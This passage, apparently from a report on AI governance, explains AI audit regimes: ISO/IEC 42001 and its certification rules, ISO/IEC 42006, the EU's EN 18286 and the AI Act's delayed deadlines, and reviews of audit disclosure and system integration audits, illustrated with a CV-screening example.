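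An audit could combine a short list of strictly defined measurements with an open search for other harms. New York City's rules already allow auditors to examine more than the law requires. But Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required groups, so lawmakers who want an open search will probably have to require it.

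## The first certifiable AI management standard and the rules for its certifiers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for an AI management system, in December 2023, and companies began receiving accredited certificates within a year. The standard sets detailed requirements for how a company manages its AI but none for how well a system must perform. New York's law, by contrast, prescribes one measurement and barely covers management.

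The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a company that trains models to a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces its text without changes.

### Clauses, assessments and controls

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, the people with a stake in its AI, and the activities that the management system covers |
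| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documentation |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, conduct internal audits and have top management review the system |
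| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes |

The standard has the same clause numbers and titles as ISO's other management-system standards, including ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security (ISO/IEC, 2023). A company with a certified security system can therefore extend its internal audits and document controls to AI instead of creating new ones.

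Clause 6 contains much of what is specific to AI, including two overlapping assessments. In the AI risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could help it achieve its AI objectives or prevent it from doing so, then estimates the consequences and, where applicable, the likelihood. The AI system impact assessment covers how a system's deployment, use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment. Otherwise, a company could overlook a harm to job applicants that did not threaten its own objectives.

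The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it at its current level. Annex A lists 38 of them in nine areas:

| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Document a policy for developing or using AI |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess the effects on individuals and groups |
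| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system |
| Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report harmful effects |
| Use of AI | 3 | Use each system only as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the organisation and its partners |

An organisation does not have to use every control, and it can add its own. It must record its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An employer that only buys AI tools might exclude the control on documenting a system's design, because it does not design any. Annex B explains how to implement each control, but organisations can depart from this guidance without giving a reason. Annexes C and D provide background on possible objectives, sources of risk and use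 in different sectors.

Unlike most of the frameworks in Sewandono's survey, ISO/IEC 42001 covers the environment. An organisation must determine whether climate change is relevant to its management system. Annex B lists greenhouse gas emissions among the possible effects on society, but the standard does not limit them.

### One risk from start to finish

Suppose a company sells a CV-screening tool that lowers the scores of applicants with employment gaps. This could disadvantage parents and people who have been ill.

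The company first sets risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It decides that, for otherwise identical CVs, a one-year gap may reduce the share of applicants the tool recommends by at most five percentage points. In the impact assessment, it notes that qualified people could lose job opportunities. It also foresees that some employers will reject everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs, even though it sells the tool only as an aid to recruiters. Tests then show that the gap reduces the share by 12 percentage points. In the risk assessment, the company compares this result with its limit and gives the risk a high priority.

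The company decides to retrain the model without employment dates, test for the problem before every release and check its customers' results each quarter. When it compares these measures with Annex A, it notices that applicants have no way to report unfair scores, so it adds one. Part of its statement of applicability might look like this:

| Control in Annex A | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
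| Verification and validation | Included | Each release needs a test for the effect of employment gaps |
| Operation and monitoring | Included | Customers' applicants may differ from the test data |
| External reporting | Included | Applicants may notice problems that the tests miss |
| Processes for responsible use of AI | Excluded | The company sells AI but does not use any itself |

A second round of tests finds a difference of three points. The responsible managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

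Six months later, a quarterly check finds a difference of eight points. An engineer had released an update without testing it because the change seemed minor. Under clause 10, the company must fix the immediate problem, find its cause, look for similar cases and check that the solution worked. It withdraws the update, searches for other untested releases and changes its software so that nobody can release a version without a test result.

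The management system caught this fault because the company had chosen a relevant test and a fairly strict limit. With a limit of 15 points, the original tool would have passed.

### The certification cycle

A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, which follows ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces most of the rules. The cycle normally lasts three years:

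1. **Application.** The company states what it wants to certify, describes its sites and outsourced work, and names any consultants who helped with its management system. The certifier checks that it has the expertise for the audit, and may decline.
2. **Stage 1 audit.** The auditors study the documents, including the AI policy and risk assessment, to decide whether the company is ready for a full audit. They point out anything that could become a nonconformity.
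3. **Stage 2 audit.** The auditors check that the company follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, observe their work and examine a sample of records. For the CV-screening tool, they might pick ten releases and ask for the test results for each.
4. **Nonconformities.** If two of the ten results are missing, the auditors record the requirement that the company failed to meet and the evidence. They may not suggest a solution, so the company has to find the cause and propose one. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity, meaning one that affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan is enough.
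5. **Decision.** Someone who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.
6. **Surveillance.** The certifier returns at least once a calendar year until the year of renewal, and the first visit must take place within 12 months of the decision. These audits can be narrower than the first one, but they always cover complaints, changes, internal audits and earlier nonconformities.
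7. **Renewal.** In the third year, before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole management system again.

If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. After granting the certificate, it can visit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. It can suspend the certificate for serious or persistent failures.

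The company must promptly report major changes to its management system. A new version of a model is not necessarily such a change, so a tool could change many times between annual visits without a report. The company has to catch any problems in between through its own monitoring.

The required audit methods include interviews, observation, and a review of documents and records. Auditors can therefore finish an audit without testing an AI system themselves.

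### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to management systems of every kind, so it does not specify what an auditor needs to know about AI. ISO/IEC 42006 supplements it by specifying that knowledge (ISO, 2025). The newer standard was published on 7 July 2025, and its aims are competence, consistency and reliability among certifiers (IEC, 2025).

Each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
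- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- recent experience of at least ten days of auditing or three management-system audits.

The team as a whole must know all the controls in Annex A and understand technologies such as machine learning. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system.

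A team leader normally needs experience under someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could have met that condition in 2025, when the rules were published, so certifiers may accept three ISO/IEC 27001 audits instead until the end of 2027. Until then, the leader of an AI audit may have previously audited only information security.

The new standard also limits how much certifiers can save by doing shorter audits. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, each certifier uses its own procedure to decide how long an audit should take. ISO/IEC 42006 instead sets out the calculation in a compulsory annex, and the contents list from ISO/IEC (2025) shows another nine pages of guidance with worked examples. A certifier can divide the required time among its auditors but cannot reduce the total. It must schedule extra time if it needs to evaluate a company's corrective actions.

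Other rules protect the auditors' independence and access. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits or outsource the certification work. Before the audit, it must ask whether the company intends to withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If it can't audit properly without that information, the audit must wait until the company provides access. This rule could help with the lack of access that many outside auditors reported in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, although the certifier decides how much information is enough.

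The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services.

### How certification began without these rules

Certification started before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so accreditors had to decide for themselves what to expect of AI auditors. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, describes how the Standards Council of Canada did this. Before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the Council ran a two-part pilot that assessed organisations against a draft of the standard and reviewed individual AI products and services.

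The pilot showed that auditors needed inventories of a company's AI systems and records of where its data came from. It also highlighted the risks of models a company gets from others. The Council used the results to revise its requirements and its training for assessors. It then accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, and began moving the firm to the final version after it was published.

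In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for accreditation on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page, alongside its own Accreditation Rule 59. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) also describes compliance with the new standard as necessary for accreditation.

Certificates from 2024 and 2026 may therefore look alike but have been issued under different rules on auditor experience and audit length. This difference should shrink as certifiers carry out surveillance and renewal audits under the new rules.

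Some certifiers still work without accreditation. MHM Advisory's Jose Costa cautioned against their cheap certificates, though Costa's firm competes with them.

### How many certificates exist and what one of them covers

There is no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such figures, but GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) does not list the standard. It reports 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. *LAAF* (August 2026), a paper on accountability for language model applications, still describes the evidence of adoption as thin and attributes this to the late start of accredited certification, in 2024 and 2025.

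At least four certifiers are accredited: MHM Advisory, DEKRA, DQS and BSI, the British Standards Institution. In November 2025, DEKRA (2025) announced its accreditation by ANAB, and BSI announced accreditation by UKAS and its Dutch counterpart, RvA. CEPA, a policy institute, dates the UKAS accreditation to January 2026. DQS (2026) received ANAB's accreditation in February 2026, and BSI received it in March. The real number of accredited certifiers is probably much higher, since BSI was already describing the market as increasingly crowded in 2025.

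A certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, became the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate. The certificate covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, had no findings.

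The 2024 announcement did not include Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, so it gave Rekognition's customers no assurance. Bedrock also provides models from other companies, and a certificate for AWS's management system does not cover how those companies trained them. "No findings" means that the auditors identified no nonconformities in what they examined, not that Transcribe makes few mistakes.

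### The case against certifying management

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can earn a certificate without its AI reaching any particular level of performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that a certificate does not show that a given system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes a similar point about AI that controls physical systems, such as robotaxis. It proposes keeping the management audit's result and adding a separate diagnosis of the system's safety and security.

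ISO/IEC 42001 does expect organisations to have performance criteria, but they choose the criteria themselves. Annex B gives the example of the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a CV-screening tool, precision is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable for the job. Recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool recommends. If precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.6, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.69. One company might require an F1 score of 0.65 and another 0.9, and both could receive a certificate. Neither score would show whether the tool works equally well for men and women.

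An auditor can still find that a company has missed the objectives of its management system, since checking whether it has met them is one purpose of the audit under ISO/IEC 42006. That check also gives companies a reason to choose easy objectives.

A certificate does not establish compliance with the law either. ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit, and Autischer and colleagues write that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard (iTeh Standards' *Information technology* page lists a 2026 Slovenian edition as EN ISO/IEC 42001), but this status alone creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. A different standard, EN 18286, was written to support the Act.

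### The case for it

Defenders of the design argue that good management makes good results more likely over time. A management system also covers all the AI within its scope, not just one tool. Sartoretto adds that this approach matches how buyers and regulators already evaluate companies.

The standard also has to suit organisations of every kind, and a hospital and a music-streaming service could not sensibly share an error limit. Sartoretto therefore describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "intentionally general" and recommends that companies in riskier fields combine it with a sector scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as schemes for food safety and forestry products already do.

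*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a similar division of labour, in which laws set general goals, standards turn them into requirements, separate documents and tools provide the test procedures and measurements, and certification comes last. ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the second layer, so it does not need to contain a test for bias if another document does. But Agarwal and Nene also found that standardised assessment procedures are often missing.

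This is a good defence of the standard, but it is also an admission that a certificate is not enough for high-risk uses. A hospital considering a certified supplier should ask which systems the certificate covers, what performance the supplier requires of them and how they did in its tests. The supplier may refuse to answer, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to share its controls with interested parties only "as appropriate".

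### Did older certificates predict better results?

Research on older standards offers some evidence that management systems can improve results without prescribing them. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were much less likely to go out of business than similar non-adopters. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates also fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

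These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about the quality of the companies' products. Matching cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek certification. Customers may also have preferred certified suppliers, which would increase sales even if nothing else changed.

The environmental standard ISO 14001 is a closer parallel, because it requires companies to manage their environmental effects without setting limits on pollution. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance and tried to correct for facilities choosing whether to seek certification.

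This is the better evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 because it concerns the harm the standard was meant to reduce. But those facilities also faced legal limits on pollution, and regulators collected data on their emissions. Many AI systems have no comparable limits or public records of harm, so a certified company may face less pressure to improve.

A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need the same measure of harm for certified and uncertified companies, such as the rate at which their hiring tools reject qualified applicants. It would also need time, because certificates granted in 2024 will not complete their first three-year cycle until 2027.

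## Europe's first AI standard written to support a law

EN 18286 describes the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company manages its work, but it measures that work against the law instead of the company's own objectives. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, published it in July 2026. Most of the other standards meant to support the Act are unfinished, which is partly why the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

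### From request to publication

Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* traces the standard to a May 2023 request from the European Commission, made before the EU adopted the Act. The Commission amended the request in January 2025. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standard, but its project for a quality management standard was approved only in October 2024.

By the following spring the whole programme was late. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. At the time, the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies might have had only weeks to apply the standards, or no time.

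National standards bodies normally vote twice on a European standard. They vote and comment on a draft during the public enquiry, then hold a formal vote after the committee has revised it. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the second vote if the first was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the boards also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that the boards had already frozen new AI projects outside the Commission's request.

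When a draft skips the formal vote, the committee deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version, so it may publish a text with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The law firm CMS reported that some drafters expected the process to seriously harm standardisation. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the hardest subjects in the programme.

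EN 18286 seems to have taken the slower route. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue page, records that a formal vote closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July.

A complaint about the openness of the process also led the European Ombudsman to open an inquiry in September 2025 into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability when adopting AI standards. The European Commission (2026) replied to the inquiry, which ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration.

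A published standard gains legal effect only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a standard for citation after checking that it accurately reflects the Act. Digital Policy Alert reports that EN 18286 was cited through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and became applicable on 14 October 2026. Such decisions can include restrictions that exclude part of a standard from the presumption of conformity, so a company that intends to rely on EN 18286 should read the decision as well as the standard.

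### What a provider has to do

The Act places most of its high-risk duties on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Article 17 lists 13 things that the provider's quality management system must include. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft sent out for the enquiry, turned each of them into more detailed requirements:

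| Article 17(1) | Subject | Example from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Strategy for complying with the law | Decide how to meet each legal requirement and review every change to a system |
| (b) | Design | Turn the law into system requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable |
| (c) | Quality control in development | Verify that each system meets its specifications |
| (d) | Testing and validation | Set numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting test results |
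| (e) | Technical specifications | Justify any solution that is not an officially recognised one |
| (f) | Data management | Define procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and destroying data |
| (g) | Risk management | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| (h) | Monitoring after sale | Monitor each system until nobody uses it any more |
| (i) | Serious incidents | Report a death within ten days |
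| (j) | Communication | Tell the relevant authorities and customers about nonconformities |
| (k) | Records | Write the documentation for auditors, in an official EU language |
| (l) | Resources and supplies | Set criteria for choosing suppliers |
| (m) | Accountability | Give a specific role responsibility for approving risk controls |

The published version numbers its clauses differently, but the outline in BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) covers the same subjects.

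Under the draft, the company whose CV-screening tool marks down applicants with employment gaps would first identify the laws that apply to the tool. It would then write a system requirement, such as a maximum difference in recommendation rates between otherwise identical CVs with and without a gap. It would have to state the limit and the test conditions in its test plan so that somebody else could repeat the test. The company would have to finish validation before selling the tool and monitor the tool afterwards. If it could not see the results, it would have to give employers instructions on how to help with the monitoring.

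If an engineer later changed the tool, the company would have to check whether the change was a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the tool's legal compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider of a system that keeps learning can plan for changes by documenting them in advance, along with the tests and limits each new version must meet. These requirements are stricter than the certification rules for ISO/IEC 42001, which do not necessarily require a company to report a new model version.

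The draft's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are unusually precise for a management standard. Providers have two days to report incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 for all others. They may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Other parts of the draft are only recommendations, which standards express with "should" instead of the "shall" used for requirements. Providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, and the provisions on environmental impact are also recommendations. An example beside one of the consultation recommendations describes consulting workers and their representatives as essential when developing a recruitment system, but an example cannot create a requirement. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation,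 still describes the standard as a stronger safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

The draft also lets the provider set the pass marks. It requires a limit for each test, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not, but two companies could choose different limits for employment gaps. The law rules out limits that permit illegal discrimination, but it rarely gives a number, and the standards that might help with bias and accuracy do not exist yet.

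### How far the presumption reaches

An annex to the draft lists the parts of the Act for which the standard was meant to provide a presumption of conformity. They include all 13 points of Article 17(1), the monitoring duties in Article 72 and the basic duty in Article 11 to draw up technical documentation. The annex marks Article 17(2), which lets providers scale the quality management system to their size, as not covered. Risk management is covered only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, and the separate standard for that article is unfinished.

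It is also legally uncertain whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* summarises Article 40, the source of the presumption, as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Those requirements concern the AI system, while Article 17 concerns the provider's organisation. Before the standard was published, Smith wrote that it would "hopefully" provide the presumption for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* makes a stronger claim, that the standard "changes everything". The standard is clearly useful in practice, because Article 17 previously had none, but its exact legal effect depends on the Act and the citation decision.

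### Why ISO/IEC 42001 could not do the job

According to Smith, the Commission's AI Office made clear in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act as adopted. The two differ mainly in what counts as a risk and how much the company may decide for itself.

In ISO/IEC 42001, the risk assessment starts with the organisation's AI objectives. CEN-CENELEC's draft instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means damage to people's health, interference with their fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. When judging the severity of harm to fundamental rights, a provider considers factors such as how many people the system affects, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the people at risk are under 18.

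Suppose the CV-screening tool rejects parents who took time off, but employers like it and nobody complains. The tool may pose little risk to the company's sales, but it poses a serious risk to the applicants' right to equal treatment. ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment would cover those applicants, but the company sets the criteria for accepting the risk. Under EN 18286, the company has to meet the legal requirements whatever its objectives are.

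The draft follows the same logic in defining quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas quality in ISO 9001 includes meeting customers' expectations. A tool that satisfies customers could therefore still be of poor quality under the draft.

A company using ISO/IEC 42001 can also exclude Annex A controls if it justifies the decision. Smith explains that a standard supporting the Act may not leave such choices to the provider. The restriction is reasonable because following the standard is supposed to count as evidence of compliance, and a company could otherwise obtain that evidence while omitting a measure the law requires.

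The two standards still overlap. The drafters adapted ISO/IEC 42001's clauses on leadership, policy, objectives and corrective action, and included a table comparing the structure of both documents. BSI recommends this comparison to companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001. These companies could probably keep their document controls and internal audits, but they would have to add procedures for legal duties such as incident reporting.

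### Self-assessment or a notified body

The Act has two conformity assessment procedures of its own, and products that already fall under EU safety laws generally follow the procedures in those laws:

| System | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Hiring or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | Face recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has applied the necessary standards |
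| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |

Annex VI of the Act sets out internal control, in which the provider assesses its own AI system. ISO calls this a first-party assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. *capAI* was written for this procedure when the Act was still a proposal.

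Under Annex VII, an outside organisation called a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It also monitors the quality management system and assesses proposed changes to it. This resembles the certification cycle for ISO/IEC 42001, but the notified body must also reach a conclusion about the AI system itself.

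Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, for the requirements on the AI system. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are not available. EN 18286 covers almost none of the system requirements, and its companion standards are missing. Without those standards or common specifications, providers of face recognition will need a notified body. A company selling a hiring tool can assess itself whether or not any standards exist.

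EN 18286 shows that legal recognition does not depend on accredited certification. If the tracker's account of the October decision is right, the standard has reached the last of the five stages of maturity, yet most providers will be able to rely on it without an outside auditor checking their work. The authorities can still demand the documentation and investigate, but for most high-risk systems they would do so only after the product was on the market.

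### The companion standards

The draft of EN 18286 relies on a family of other standards for the technical detail. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, show where they stood in the summer of 2026:

| Subject | Article | Standard | Status in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In public enquiry until 30 July |
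| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In public enquiry until 20 August |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy in computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | Enquiry finished; committee processing comments |
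| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In public enquiry until 30 July |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

The general standard for accuracy and robustness is the hardest to track. In October 2025 it was planned as the second part of the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229 ("pr" marks a draft). By July 2026 that part dealt with transparency, and Portail Qualité's list of major projects contained no general draft on accuracy or robustness. The list included methods for evaluating computer vision and an international project on language processing, but these would be of little use to the maker of a credit-scoring model.

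The companion standards are unlikely to meet the target of late 2026. EN 18286 took almost six months from the end of its enquiry to adoption. At the same pace, the risk management and cybersecurity standards would be ready in mid-January 2027 and the logging standard in February. Skipping the formal vote could save some time. The drafts on bias and data have no realistic chance of publication in 2026. A 12-week enquiry that opened in September would end between late November and late December, and the comments would still need processing.

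The duties in Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 therefore have no finished European standard. The same is true of the detailed content of the technical documentation, because EN 18286 covers only the basic duty to have it.

Providers must meet these duties with or without a standard. The CEN-CENELEC draft allows them to use other standards or their own technical solutions, as long as they document which legal requirements remain uncovered and give objective evidence that they have met each one. Its example is a company that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment. This is more work than following a recognised standard, and the company bears the risk that an authority will disagree with its reasoning.

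### The postponed deadlines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives providers more time to comply. According to its recitals, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

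There are two new dates, which Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) compares with the old ones:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

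The extra time may be barely enough for providers of hiring tools. EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its reported citation. If the drafts on bias and data entered their enquiries in September 2026 and take equally long, the Official Journal will cite them in August or September 2027. Providers would then have roughly three months to retest their systems before the duties begin.

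## Reviews of 2025 and 2026 on whole systems and continuous evidence

Under most audit frameworks, an auditor examines a system and writes a report that is expected to hold for a while. This is difficult for many AI products because they combine parts from several companies, and any part can change without notice. Reviews published in 2025 and 2026 cover what audit reports disclose, how auditors examine systems made of connected parts, and whether existing frameworks can handle evidence that arrives continuously.

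### What reports disclose

Readers need to know the conditions of a test to interpret its result. If an auditor reports that a model refused every dangerous request, it matters whether the auditor had two days or two months, and whether the developer chose and paid the auditor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for reporting such conditions, based on 25 earlier papers and refined through interviews with experts.

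They then checked 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, along with 21 governance documents, including the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the safety policies of six AI companies. The table counts the documents and reports that received any credit for each feature in the template:

| Feature | Governance documents that ask for it (of 21) | Reports that disclose anything about it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
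| Who the auditors are | 11 | 12 |
| What they evaluated | 15 | 20 |
| How they evaluated it | 13 | 20 |
| Their access and resources | 2 | 7 |
| Integrity of the process, such as payment and conflicts of interest | 8 | 3 |
| Review and communication | 16 | 18 |

Only three reports gave any information on integrity, and they mostly described contracts with people hired to provide a human comparison rather than contracts with the auditors. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results obsolete, such as further training of the model or a new use for it.

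The 21 governance documents vary in kind and include a Brazilian bill, a repealed US executive order and declarations from three international summits. A diplomatic declaration would not be expected to specify details such as an auditor's computing budget. Without the three declarations, the figure for integrity rises to 8 of 18, but the figure for access is still very low, at 2 of 18. One of those two documents is the International AI Safety Report, which has no legal force. The other is the EU's entry, which combines the AI Act with an unfinished draft of a code of practice.

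The scoring was also coarse, giving a governance document the same credit for a brief recommendation as for a detailed template. The reports' scores reflect disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get full marks for review by explaining why it had not been reviewed.

### Audits of connected parts

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, attribute the crashes largely to failures of system integration. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training to counter its errors. Testing only the software could not have revealed the gap in the pilots' training.

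A system integration audit checks how the parts of a system work with each other and with the people who use it. Such audits are mandatory for aircraft. They require independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level. Davis and colleagues identify three places where AI systems need similar checks, which a hospital can illustrate:

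- **Between components:** a data connection changes the format of patients' records on the way to a diagnostic model, which then makes mistakes.
- **Between a system and its surroundings:** doctors rely on the model's recommendations in a way the developer did not expect.
- **Between AI systems:** a language model summarises a patient's record, and a second model uses the incomplete summary to estimate the risk of treatment.

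A system can also lose its connection to a model. Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Testing Claude's answers would not have revealed this risk.

Davis and colleagues studied how researchers audit these connections, gathering 4,259 documents from six databases and their own collection. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they screened 2,791 and kept 58. Of these, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. At most two (fewer than 5%) cited an established standard or certification.

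The audits also fell short of aerospace practice in that nearly three-quarters relied on an internal approach and only about a quarter discussed outside vendors' involvement, although a vendor may control the part that fails. General-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together accounted for just 29.3% of the documents.

Many audits that claimed to examine a system mainly measured its model. One audit of melanoma-detection systems, for example, used measures such as sensitivity, the share of actual melanomas that a model identifies. This shows how well the model classifies images, but not whether a clinic receives the result or acts on it. Technical performance appeared in 69% of the documents, far more often than the three qualities specific to integration:

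| Quality | What the auditor checks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Whether connected parts work together, for example after a software update | 10.3% |
| Completeness | Whether each part has everything it needs, such as all relevant categories of patient data | 8.6% |
| Oversight | Whether someone has clear authority over decisions | 6.9% |

These figures describe research better than they describe commercial practice. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that academic databases may under-represent work by industry and community groups. Researchers also have more reason to publish a new method than a routine application of an old one, which probably raises the 65.5%.

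The search ended in November 2024, shortly after the first accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates were issued and before ISO/IEC 42006 and EN 18286 were published. It excluded standards from ISO and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, so the review cannot show how well those standards cover integration. But almost none of the 58 documents cited older standards for software or medical devices, which were already available.

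### How findings go out of date

Connections between systems matter even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use tools such as search engines and email. Suppose a hiring agent reads CVs, looks up applicants online, remembers recruiters' feedback and invites people to interviews. In March, an auditor finds that it invites equally qualified men and women at the same rate.

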